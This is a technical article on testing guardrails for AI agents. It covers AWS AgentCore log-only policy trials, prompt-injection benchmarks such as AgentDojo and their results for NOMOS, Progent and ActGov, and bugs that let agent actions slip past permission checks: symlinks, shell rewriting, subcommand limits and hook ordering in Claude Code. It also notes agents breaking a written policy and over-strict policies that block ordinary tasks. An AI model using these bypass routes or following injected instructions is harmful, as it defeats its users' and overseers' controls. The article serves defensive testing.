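The trial rule matches three requests but would change the outcome for only one customer. AgentCore reports matches and flips separately, and the flips are the better guide to what will happen when the shop enforces the rule. Someone at the shop still has to look at the flipped requests and decide whether the change is right, because live traffic has no equivalent of the benchmark score that NOMOS could use for each run.

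A trial `permit` can flip a decision from deny to allow. If the shop tried a `<= 500` refund rule beside its faulty `< 500` rule, an otherwise valid refund of exactly $500 would appear as a flip and expose the bug.

This kind of trial shows the effect of adding a policy, so it cannot preview the effect of loosening an existing prohibition. If the shop wanted to extend the limit from 90 days to 120, a trial `forbid` at 120 days would never produce a flip, because the active rule already refuses every request that the new one would.

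The engine also evaluates each trial policy separately. Suppose the shop tries a `permit` for refunds of up to $1,000 and a `forbid` for refunds over $800. A $900 refund on a recent order counts as a flip for the `permit`, because adding that rule alone would allow it, but not for the `forbid`, because the shop already refuses such refunds. If the shop then activates both, the $900 refund is still refused, so the flip counted for the `permit` doesn't happen.

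AWS also offers log-only trials for rules that depend on earlier calls in a session, which Cedar Analysis cannot check. Live traffic is useful for testing these rules because it contains overlapping calls that a test author might not think to write. InfoQ notes that such rules can take longer to evaluate as the log of past events grows.

### Promotion and demotion

To promote a policy, the administrator changes its mode from `LOG_ONLY` to `ACTIVE`. Its name, ID and definition stay the same, and the change takes effect within a few seconds. The administrator can also demote an active policy to `LOG_ONLY`, and the engine then stops enforcing it but keeps recording its results. Under default deny, demoting a `forbid` may allow calls that the shop used to refuse, and demoting a `permit` may block calls that the shop used to allow.

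A new policy is active by default, so anyone who leaves out the setting skips the trial. The sample command in AWS's documentation for creating a trial policy also makes the service ignore the analyzer's findings. If someone copies it, the service won't automatically reject a policy with impossible or overly broad conditions.

### Two settings called LOG_ONLY

AgentCore uses the name `LOG_ONLY` for a second setting, which applies to the whole policy engine. With the engine in `LOG_ONLY`, the gateway does not enforce any of the engine's decisions, including those from active policies. When AWS previewed the product in December 2025, it already offered a choice between enforcing decisions and only logging them.

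| Engine setting | Policy setting | Can the policy block a call? |
|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | `ACTIVE` | yes |
| `ENFORCE` | `LOG_ONLY` | no |
| `LOG_ONLY` | `ACTIVE` | no |
| `LOG_ONLY` | `LOG_ONLY` | no |

An administrator who promotes a policy but forgets the engine setting will see the policy listed as `ACTIVE` although it stops nothing. The separate `status` field in each entry can also be confusing. In AWS's sample output, a trial policy has the status `ACTIVE` even though its enforcement mode is `LOG_ONLY`.

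AWS recommends the engine setting for watching a whole set of policies before enforcing any of them, and the policy setting for trying one new rule in production. The policy setting keeps enforcing the shop's active policies during the trial, while the engine setting suspends them too. Both settings let through a call that only the trial rule would refuse.

### Choosing a threshold

Some rules depend on a score from a model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that policies could use the results of AWS's model-based guardrails, which look for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. A rule might refuse any request whose score for violent content is above 0.7. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

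AWS advises running such a rule in log-only mode for days or weeks and collecting the scores. A team that has requests already labelled as harmless or malicious can then calculate precision (the share of blocked requests that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious requests that the rule blocks) at each threshold. A team without labels can sample requests with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and uncertain middle scores (0.4 to 0.7), and label them by hand.

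Suppose the shop has 200 labelled messages, 20 of them malicious.

| Threshold | Malicious blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 180 | 56% | 95% |
| 0.65 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 180 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 100% | 60% |

The middle row's precision depends on how common attacks are, so it may be a worse compromise than it looks. Among 10,000 live messages with 10 malicious ones, the same error rates would mean blocking about 167 harmless messages and eight or nine attacks, a precision of about 5%. Live scores help because they show how many ordinary requests fall above each threshold.

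In AWS's example, the administrator observes the rule at a threshold of 0.7 and promotes it at 0.65. The promoted rule will block more than the trial's flip count suggests, so the administrator also needs the scores between the two thresholds. The documentation is inconsistent about whether those scores are available. According to the workflow description, the policy emits a score for every request, but the metrics table mentions scores only for policies that matched.

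### When the log stays quiet

AWS treats the number of decision flips as the main signal for promoting a trial policy, and says that a count that stays at zero means the policy "will not block current traffic". But the engine sometimes evaluates only part of the trial set, and the log may then lack entries for that request. A separate metric counts these cases, so a team that watches only the flips could mistake missing results for an absence of flips. The lists of matches and flips also stop at 1,000 entries per request, though only a very large set of trial policies would reach that limit.

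A team may also look for the results in the wrong place. During the preview, Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reported that the ordinary logs didn't show whether the engine would have allowed or denied a call, and used traces instead. AWS's current documentation also directs administrators to traces for individual requests and to metrics for totals.

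Even a complete log provides little evidence about rare calls. If the new policy would wrongly block one legitimate call in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 calls has about a 37% chance of including no such call. With 3,000 calls, the chance is about 5%. Both figures assume that the calls are independent and that traffic stays the same. A trial in October may contain hardly any of the returns that follow Christmas, however many calls it covers.

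Attacks don't arrive at a steady rate, since an attacker chooses when to try and what to send. If nobody attacks during the trial, a working rule against attacks and a broken one both produce no flips. The AgentDojo rules that looked for an argument under the wrong name refused nothing in any run, so a log-only trial would have shown no problems with them.

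## Regression suites of adversarial tool calls

A team can stage attacks itself instead of waiting for one during a log-only trial, and keep them as a regression suite. This is a fixed set of cases that the team reruns after every change to catch anything that has become worse. The quickest way is to send forbidden calls straight to the policy engine, as a unit test does. Other suites run a real agent, plant malicious instructions in the data it reads, and check what it did. This takes longer and the results vary, but the agent may make calls that a test author would not think of, or try another route when the policy refuses the first one.

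### How AgentDojo stages an attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented the suite that NOMOS and several other systems use. Each case pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's injected goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The attacker never talks to the agent directly, so the suite puts the attacker's instructions in a file, message or web page that the agent reads while working on the user's task.

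The suite has four simulated environments, and in each one it pairs every user task with every injected goal.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are for the first version, which was designed for people to add to, on the view that a fixed set of attacks would be of limited use.

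Each environment has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or a list of bank transactions, which the agent's tools can read and change. When the agent finishes, one small program checks the state and the agent's answer to determine whether the agent completed the user's task. Another determines whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the model judging it.

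The suite reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A policy that refused every call would have an attack success rate of zero, so this rate means little without the other two figures.

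A low attack success rate can also have causes unrelated to any policy. In the original experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

### Blocked attacks and attacks that never happened

AgentDojo doesn't come with a policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for the banking environment. NOMOS compiled it into three rules:

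1. Money may go only to a recipient whom the user has named or who already appears in the account's transaction history.
2. A new password must come from the user.
3. The agent may not make a change that nothing in the user's messages asks for.

They ran all 144 banking pairs twice. Without the rules, attacks succeeded in 134 of 288 pairs (46.5%). With the rules, none did.

In another attack, called "adaptive", the planted text included false claims about the facts the rules check, such as whether the user had approved a payment. The attack succeeded in 34.7% of pairs without the rules and in none with them. NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a claim that the agent has read and repeats does not affect the decision.

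The rate would also be zero if the agent had ignored the planted instructions, so Yu and colleagues counted the pairs in which the agent made a call containing the attacker's account number or password.

| Attack | Rules | Pairs | Agent attempted the attacker's call | Rules blocked it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | off | 288 | 142 | – | 134 |
| Standard | on | 288 | 122 | 122 | 0 |
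| Adaptive | off | 144 | 55 | – | 50 |
| Adaptive | on | 144 | 61 | 61 | 0 |

With the rules on, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 183 pairs, and the rules blocked it every time. The other 249 pairs are not evidence that the rules can stop such a call, because the agent did not attempt it. If the team had reported only the 0%, readers could not have told how much of it was due to the policy.

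As in the mutation tests, a better-behaved agent makes a broken policy harder to notice. Yu and colleagues mention one model that refused most of the attacks before they reached the rules. Replaying recorded attack calls through the engine avoids this problem because the calls stay the same whichever model the agent uses.

AgentDojo's scoring can mislead in both directions. When Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the benchmark reported attack success in 11 of the 105 messaging pairs despite the policy. All 11 involved the same goal of adding an outsider to the workspace and later removing them. The benchmark checks that goal by looking at the calls the agent issued, not the final state, so it counted calls that the policy had blocked, even though nobody had joined the workspace. In two office pairs, the conversation grew too long for the model while the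 policy was blocking its calls, and the benchmark scores such a crash as a successful attack.

Across all four environments, the benchmark flagged 21 of the Llama agent's pairs, but a malicious call had run in only two. Conversely, it counted the attacks that caused the email deletions described earlier as failed attacks, because the policy had blocked the attacker's stated goal of sending data out.

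### Why three rules covered nine goals

The banking suite has nine injected goals, and the three rules stopped all of them.

| Rule that refused the call | Injected goals | Attempted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Known recipient | 7 | 128 |
| Password from the user | 1 | 35 |
| Change the user asked for | 1 | 20 |

Some of the seven goals in the first row are to steal money, and others are to smuggle out private information along with a payment. All of them require a transfer to an account the user has never dealt with. The rule checks only the recipient, so the amount, the accompanying message and the attacker's wording make no difference. The goal in the last row is to redirect an existing scheduled payment. This uses a tool that the recipient rule doesn't cover, but the broader rule about requested changes does.

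Yu and colleagues put this more formally. A policy can evaluate a limited set of conditions on a call, such as "the recipient is unknown". Let `c(x)` be the set of conditions that hold for the call that attack `x` needs. If `c(x) = c(y)`, the policy must give `x` and `y` the same decision, because it cannot tell them apart. The number of rules a team needs therefore depends on how many different sets of conditions the attacks produce, which was three here.

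This also limits what a large suite can show. The 183 blocked pairs mostly test the same rule repeatedly, and another hundred ways of asking for a transfer to a stranger would add little. A legitimate call can also meet the same conditions as an attack. One user task is to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill, and the recipient rule blocks that payment as well.

### Payments to a known payee

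In 8 of the 288 standard pairs, an injected instruction led to a payment that the rules let through. The attacker wanted to receive a payment containing the account number of someone the user knew. The agent usually misunderstood and sent the money to that person, and in one case it paid someone else. All the recipients were in the transaction history, so the recipient rule allowed the payments.

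The rule about requested changes did not help either. Under the policy, nothing in a retrieved document can justify a change the user didn't ask for, but the program that checks this condition treats any payment to a known payee as requested. AgentDojo records these pairs as failed attacks because the attacker got nothing.

The same thing happened in 7 of the 144 adaptive pairs. The 15 payments totaled $1,320. With Llama as the agent, it happened in 11 of 140 pairs, and the total was $41,250. Of that, $40,000 left the account during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues say a rule tying each payment to a request for that specific payment would fix this, but they have not tested it.

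The banking suite doesn't include the goal of making the agent pay a known payee. The team found the gap only because the agent misread an instruction and the team looked beyond the benchmark's score.

### Progent and policies written for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request, instead of compiling one policy from a company document. If the user asks for a summary of an email from Alice, the first policy might allow only a search for that email. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. An SMT solver, which Cedar Analysis also uses, checks whether each update would allow any call that the current policy refuses. Updates that only narrow the policy take effect automatically, but those that expand it need approval.

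In the Progent paper's own tests on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. For this result, every policy expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

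Yu and colleagues reran Progent's public code on the banking suite with the same small open-weight model they used in their own tests. They also ran three defences that come with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% |
| Mark tool results as data | 36.5% | 66.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each call | 31.9% | 66.0% |
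| Remove tools the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 49.7% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% |

The two weakest defences only change what the model reads, so an agent that follows the injected instructions can still make the call. Removing tools restricts the agent, but it cannot block a bad payment while allowing a good one made with the same tool.

Progent's 5.6% corresponds to 16 pairs, all from four tasks in which the user's request doesn't give the recipient's account number. Two tasks involve paying a bill and two involve refunds. A policy written from such a request cannot identify the correct account, so it allows payments to the attacker's account. In the same four tasks, the agent protected by NOMOS tried to pay the attacker 37 times, and the recipient rule blocked every attempt because it doesn't depend on the user's wording. One of the four tasks is the bill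 payment that NOMOS also blocks when it is legitimate.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its injections to each defence, found the same weakness more generally. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left details to content that an attacker could reach than when the request was precise.

The table doesn't rank Progent and NOMOS fairly, because Yu and colleagues built NOMOS and wrote its policy for this suite. Progent's public code doesn't include the hand-written policies that did best in the Progent paper's tests, and a 26-billion-parameter model may write worse policies than GPT-4o. The cause of the failures is more informative than the 5.6%, since a better model would also lack the account number.

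### Testing obedience without an attacker

An agent can break a policy even when nobody is attacking it, for example because a customer insists on a refund. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this setting. Each domain has a written policy, a database and a set of tools. The airline database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, based on a short description of who they are and what they want. In the airline and shop domains, the score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

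The simulated customer also makes mistakes, so some failed tasks are not the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined from the benchmark's predecessor, and critical errors in 12%.

A good score doesn't show that the agent obeyed the policy either. To measure obedience, Yu and colleagues checked the recorded conversations against their hand-written reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. Using the rules that NOMOS enforces would have been circular, since calls that break those rules never run.

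| Policy | NOMOS | Changes made | Broke a clause | Rate | Rate if one "yes" can cover several changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | off | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | on | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | off | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | on | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS on, because the program refused 226 attempts. An agent that hardly acts will break few rules, so Yu and colleagues also measured the share of conversations in which the agent completed the task without breaking any of the measured clauses. This share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for retail. Almost all of the retail gain depends on the strict reading of the confirmation clause. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the retail figure was already 47.1% without NOMOS.

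All three remaining airline violations concern baggage charges. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fall under the two clauses that the compiler missed. Another 14 are missing confirmations, mostly because the compiled confirmation rule doesn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The last five are changes to orders that the agent hadn't looked up first. A team could turn each of these into a regression test.

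### Auditing the measuring rules

The accuracy of the violation rates depends on the rules that produced them. Yu and colleagues audited those rules in the review of 160 calls mentioned earlier. For each of the two policies, they took 30 calls that the rules had marked as violations and 50 that the rules had passed, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge them against the clauses the rules were meant to represent.

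The model and the rules agreed on 51.6% of the calls, about what chance would produce. The team then checked the 77 disagreements against the transcripts.

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| Whether one "yes" can cover several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent listed the details properly before asking | 19 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
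| Unresolved | 1 |

In 43 cases, the answer depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The rules don't check whether the agent first described the change in enough detail, because that is hard to check automatically.

The three missed violations were all in retail, one under the refund clause and two under the exchange clause that the compiler had also missed. The sample contained only 50 of the retail calls that the rules had passed, so three misses could indicate many more. The two added rules raised the count of violations with NOMOS on from 19 to 40, the rise from 3.3% to 6.9% reported earlier. The rate without NOMOS rose much less, from 27.7% to 30.8%. NOMOS had therefore reduced violations about 4.5-fold, not eightfold as the first measurement suggested.

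The correction worsened the NOMOS figure more because the rules used to measure violations had the same two gaps as NOMOS's own rules, so the measurement had missed violations that NOMOS let through.

The team audited only the calls on which the model and the rules disagreed, so it would have missed any call that both got wrong in the same way. When given the whole policy, the model also flagged 14 calls under clauses that the measuring rules don't include. The 6.9% rate therefore covers only 11 clauses of the retail policy, and the rate for the full policy could be higher.

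### Turning failures into rules

Once a suite has found a failure, the team has to repair the policy and make sure the failure doesn't return. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) writes this as a pair of updates:

```
next policy = current policy + repairs for the failed cases
next suite  = current suite  + the failed cases
```

If every repair adds a prohibition, the policy gets stricter with each round. A suite of attacks alone would never show that the policy had become too strict, so the suite also needs ordinary tasks.

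Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, described a system in September that uses both. It builds a policy in rounds before the agent goes into service:

1. A language model drafts rules from the descriptions of the tools and from recordings of ordinary tasks.
2. The team runs the agent under the draft and collects the attacks that succeeded and the ordinary tasks that the policy blocked.
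3. The model proposes changes to the rules.
4. A solver called Z3 checks the changed policy against a list of safety requirements fixed in advance.
5. If the solver finds a problem, the model revises the rules. After the last round, a person reviews the policy and the team freezes it.

The rules don't refer to particular email addresses or files. They refer to a fixed set of facts about a call, such as whether the task permits this tool and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. Since each fact has only a few possible values, the solver can search every combination. For a set of facts `r` and a decision `v`, it looks for a solution to:

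```
valid(r) AND policy(r, v) AND NOT requirement(r, v)
```

A solution is a situation in which the policy's decision would violate the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that untrusted content must never determine where the agent sends data. If a new exception for calendar invitations allowed this under one combination of facts, the solver would return that combination as a counterexample.

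As with VeriGuard, the proof is only as good as the written requirements and the facts the policy receives. The recorded attacks have to reveal any missing requirement. A language model supplies some of the facts at runtime, including where certain arguments came from.

A model that repairs rules after each failed test could learn to pass the test without improving the policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the model not to write exceptions for individual test cases and to prefer the smallest repair. It could use evidence from attacks to restrict the agent but not to grant new permissions.

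In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 refined the policy over ten rounds, using half of the attack pairs from each suite. The team tested the final policy on the other half, with four models as the agent. Besides AgentDojo, they used AgentDyn, where the agent often has to read other people's messages or pages to find out what to do next.

| Suite | No defence | Progent | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9% | 0–0.8% | 0% |
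| AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1% | 1.1–2.9% | 0.4–0.7% |

The figures are attack success rates, and each range covers the four models. Most attacks failed even with no defence. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the protected agent attempted the attacker's call, so it is unclear how many attacks ActGov stopped.

Holding back half of the pairs is better than testing on the cases that shaped the policy, but the two halves are still similar. They come from the same suite and use the same tools, and a goal from one half can reappear in the other with a different user task. Building the policy on one suite and testing it on the other is a harder test. On AgentDyn, ActGov's policies still stopped every attack in this test, but mostly by refusing ordinary work too. The agent completed only 10% of the suite's tasks.

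The finished rules also reflect the suites they came from. Of the 19 rules, 16 apply to AgentDyn and 11 to AgentDojo, but only 8 apply to both. Some rules are general, such as the ban on deleting things unless the task calls for it. Others cover narrow situations, such as checking a bank balance after making a payment.

### When one team writes the policy and the attacks

Anyone who knows the attacks in a suite can write rules that stop them. Yu and colleagues wrote their AgentDojo policies with access to the attacks, but they give several reasons why the results are still meaningful.

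They point out that they did not write the τ²-bench policies, which say nothing about attacks, and that violations fell there too. This is good evidence that the compiler works on policies written by others, but it doesn't show how the compiler handles prompt injection, which τ²-bench doesn't test.

Their argument from the nine banking goals is stronger. A bank might have a rule about known recipients anyway, and that rule stopped seven different goals. They concede that their case is weaker for the other three environments, where several policy clauses name the things the injected goals target. They also designed two of the conditions and one of the compiler's checks with those environments in mind.

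The first version of the banking policy required a separate confirmation from the user, which AgentDojo's single-message tasks cannot provide. The team removed that requirement during development, after looking only at runs without attacks.

The adaptive attack is a weaker test than its name suggests. Yu and colleagues wrote it themselves and call it an internal stress test. It makes false claims in text, which NOMOS ignores by design, so the result was predictable. The recipient rule does rely on the account's transaction history, but AgentDojo cannot test that reliance because its injections only change text within existing records. If a false payee got into the history, the rule would accept it. Yu and colleagues suggest that policies relying on such records should add conditions, such as requiring that the user has paid this person before or confirms the payment.

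Attacks that adapt to the defence are a more demanding test than fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* optimises its injections using only feedback on whether the previous attempt succeeded, and it achieved higher attack success than fixed attacks against many defences that had looked strong. Rewording matters most for defences that judge text. A rule about recipients is less sensitive to wording, but it can still fail if the attacker pursues a goal that the suite doesn't cover.

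Generated test cases can catch some of the faults that an author overlooks. Shaw wrote Oathpost, its policy and its tests, and the 1,360 generated requests exposed a fault that the hand-written cases had missed. At one of the four places where Oathpost can intercept a call, certain very large numbers prevented the program from checking the policy. The rule limiting the number was correct, so a test of the rule alone would have passed.

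### Rerunning the suite after each change

Many tools now support rerunning a suite after every policy change, but few teams have published what their reruns found. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* comes close, with a demonstration on a bank's support agent. The agent had to verify authorization before reading or changing sensitive customers' data. The bank's code correctly enforced this for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called that code.

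Microsoft generated 72 test prompts from the requirement, froze them, and ran three versions of the agent on them. The original version broke the requirement in 8% of cases. A more defensive prompt reduced this to 6%. A Rego rule reduced it to zero by checking the customer's risk level regardless of which service supplied the data. None of the versions refused legitimate requests. The cases were synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about real banks, but the fault is plausible. A regression suite that covered only deposit accounts would have kept passing as the bank added unprotected services. Microsoft recommends running a regression suite automatically on each change, and also testing on cases that were not used to design the rule.

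OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project from a software security nonprofit, turns known ways of abusing an agent into tests that a team can rerun after changing a prompt, model, tool or approval process. The documentation for clawpatrol, which checks agents' actions against rules, describes a simpler method. The user saves real actions as small files, each with the expected decision, and the program rechecks them whenever someone uploads a change. If a decision has changed, the program prints the old and new decisions.

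A saved decision can be wrong from the start, and the suite will then preserve the error. A change can also be deliberate, so someone has to decide whether to correct the policy or the expected answer. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes doing this for Crewroom, a desktop program for running agents. After every change, Joshi reruns a table of several thousand permission decisions, reviews the rows that have changed and approves the intended ones. Each new protective mechanism also gets an attack test. Joshi built the program, wrote the tests and assessed the results without a second reviewer, but still found that 14 of the 30 items on the paper's checklist did not hold for Crewroom, including the one about which permission rules take precedence.

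## Flaws in the guardrail's own code

A correct, well-tested rule can still fail to stop a call. Other code has to work out what the agent is asking for before the shop's engine can compare a refund with the $500 limit, and more code has to carry out the engine's decision. A bug in either place can let through a call that the rule forbids, and a unit test that gives the engine an already parsed request won't reveal it. The rules also come from a file, which someone else may have written or changed.

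Many of the public examples concern Claude Code. Anthropic publishes detailed release notes for it, so the number of known flaws is a poor guide to how it compares with other agents.

### Files with more than one path

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so one document can have several paths. A rule against reading a document has to work whichever path the agent uses. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, reports that Claude Code's deny rules ignored symbolic links, so the agent could read a file the user had denied if it could reach a link to that file. Anthropic fixed this, but in February 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reported the same failure in all versions before 2.1.7. Neither entry explains whether the first fix was incomplete or a later change undid it.

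Some allow rules had a related fault. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, until April 2026 they checked only the path the agent had asked for and not where it led. Anthropic now documents opposite tests for the two kinds of rule:

```
allow rule applies:  it covers the requested path AND the real path
deny rule applies:   it covers the requested path OR  the real path
```

If the two paths give different answers, the agent gets less access. A link can also change after the check, so when a tool opens the file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. Version 2.1.268, later in 2026, fixed another case, in which the rule itself named a folder through a link.

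These rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises as reading or writing files, but not programs that open files by themselves. To restrict such programs, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, where the operating system applies the restriction to every process.

### Commands that the shell rewrites

Shell commands are harder to check than paths because a shell such as Bash changes the text it receives before running it. It fills in variables, expands abbreviations and runs any commands nested inside others. A filter that searches the original text for forbidden words may therefore approve something quite different from what runs.

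The security firm Adversa AI tested the command filters of 11 open-source coding and computer-use agents. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reported in July that an attacker could get past the filters in 10 of them, potentially exposing login keys and cloud credentials. Filters that split a command into words before checking it did better than plain text searches but still missed some cases. Only Continue blocked everything Adversa tried, by combining several checks. Adversa concluded that text matching is an unsound basis for a guardrail. The result applies only to the filters, and a sandbox could still limit the damage when one fails.

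Several vulnerability records for Claude Code describe errors of this type. In August 2025, GitLab recorded that the agent's built-in list of safe commands had been too broad until version 1.0.4. That December, it recorded that errors in parsing shell syntax had made it possible to bypass the check for read-only commands, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.93. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reports that Claude Code misread a feature of the Zsh shell, so the agent could write files outside the project's folder without asking. Anthropic had already sent users the fix when the record appeared in February.

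The person who approves a command depends on this code too. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) describes August fixes for two faults. One hid parts of a command from the permission check, and the other hid parts from the approval dialog, so even a careful user could approve a command without seeing all of it. In late October, Anthropic stopped users from approving a recently blocked call if they couldn't read all of it.

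Adversa also found a flaw in how Claude Code handled a line containing many commands. The program split the line and checked each part, but only up to a fixed number of parts. According to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, if a line had more parts than that, the program asked the user for permission, even if a deny rule covered one of the commands. Asking protects less than blocking the line, because users rarely reject permission requests.

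SC Media added that Anthropic had a fix it had not yet included in public versions. Anthropic's release notes from 26 March to 18 April 2026 don't mention the limit. An entry for 1 April describes deny rules that weakened when the program couldn't parse a command, but it concerns PowerShell, a different shell. According to the current documentation, a deny rule applies if it matches any part of a compound command, including nested parts. A command too complicated for Claude Code to parse fully needs the user's approval, even if it only reads data.

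### How Codex reads compound commands

OpenAI's Codex interprets less of the shell's syntax. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a simple chain of commands made of plain words. It then checks each command against the rules and applies the strictest decision to the whole script. If the script contains anything more complicated, such as a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats the entire script as one command.

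Suppose a user's rules allow `git add`, which selects files to save in a project's history, and require a prompt for `git push`, which uploads that history.

| Script | How Codex reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git add notes.txt` | one plain command | allow |
| `git add notes.txt && git push` | two plain commands | prompt |
| `git add *.txt` | one unsplit script | the `git add` rule doesn't match |

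The behavior in the second row prevents permission for a harmless command from covering whatever follows it. The third row shows a drawback of this caution, since the user would probably have been happy to allow that command too. Rules that allow or forbid individual commands don't apply to an unsplit script, so they can't give it permission to leave the sandbox.

Claude Code analyzes loops and nested commands so that its rules cover more of what an agent writes, but this requires more parsing code, which can have bugs. Anthropic says in its documentation that a deny rule for a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

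### When the program loses the answer

Claude Code users can add hooks, which are scripts that run before a tool call and can approve it, block it or change its arguments. Claude Code then has to combine the hooks' decisions with the permission rules and the user's choices. Anthropic's release notes for April 2026 list several fixes to the code that does this.

| Release | Fault repaired |
|---|---|
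| 1 April | A hook that gave its refusal in a certain format didn't properly block the call |
| 8 April | Permissions that an administrator had removed stayed in force until a restart |
| 9 April | For some combined commands, a deny rule led only to a prompt |
| 10 April | A hook that requested a prompt overrode a deny rule |
| 15 April | Deny rules didn't check a call again after a hook had changed its arguments |

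At the shop, the last fault would occur if the engine approved a $50 refund, another program changed the amount to $5,000, and the gateway paid it out under the earlier approval. A unit test of the limit would still pass. To find the fault, a test has to send the call through the whole system and check what the refund tool received.

Claude Code's checks also mistook several harmless commands for risky ones, so it asked for permission to run them. The 9 April release stopped these requests.

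Some of these faults are hard to eliminate because each new feature adds another decision to combine with the others. In November, Anthropic changed the program to refuse a command, instead of asking about it, when a session has a prompt rule for that exact command but a broader deny rule also covers it. The same month, Anthropic gave developers who build on its agent software an option to block an action when a hook's code fails. Without that option, the hook fails open and the action goes ahead.

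### A flaw in the server around Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent can run as a server that other programs query over a network. The address of each query names the rule to evaluate, and the server turns that part of the address into a short piece of Rego. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46569* (2025) reports that specially written text in the address could become part of that code. This could make the server return a wrong decision or run a calculation heavy enough to stop it from answering. Version 1.4.0 fixed the flaw.

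pkg.go.dev's *Vulnerability Report* (2025), the record for users of the Go programming language, places the faulty functions in the server. Programs that used Open Policy Agent as a library were unaffected. The policy could be correct and the evaluator could apply it correctly, but the server would be evaluating a different question from the one the enforcement point meant to ask. Tests run with `opa test` don't go through the server, so they would not have found this.

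GitLab's record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Styra, whose team repaired the flaw, expects very few deployments to be affected, according to its notice *CVE-2025-46569*. These assessments are compatible because the score doesn't measure how many systems meet the conditions for an attack. An attacker needed either access to a server that checked addresses too loosely, or a service in front of the server that copied untrusted text into the address. Since version 1.0, the server has by default accepted connections only from its own machine.

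For teams that couldn't upgrade immediately, Styra recommended a list of the exact addresses the server should accept. The second condition also matters for the design of an agent's enforcement point. If the enforcement point always requests the same rule and sends the tool call separately as data, text from the agent never becomes part of the address.

### Compromised guardrail packages

A guardrail can also be used in an attack if someone tampers with the software before a team installs it. Guardrails AI is a Python framework for checking the output of AI applications. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) records that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Researchers noticed it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

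The attacker got in through a stolen access token. According to the project's advisory, cited by the security company Gurucul, the token belonged to an employee and let the attacker trigger automated jobs in several of the organisation's code repositories. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, identifies the package as part of a worm that steals credentials and spreads to every other package it can reach. The worm didn't target guardrails in particular.

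Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45758* reports that the maintainers told users to move to version 0.10.2 or back to 0.10.0. The maintainers also found no evidence that user data had left through their systems. That is only partly reassuring, because a program that steals credentials from a user's machine can send them elsewhere.

Testing the policy would have been little help, because a malicious package can return the correct decision on every test call while it copies passwords in the background. Teams that had pinned version 0.10.0 wouldn't have received the malicious version, but pinning also delays fixes such as the one to Open Policy Agent.

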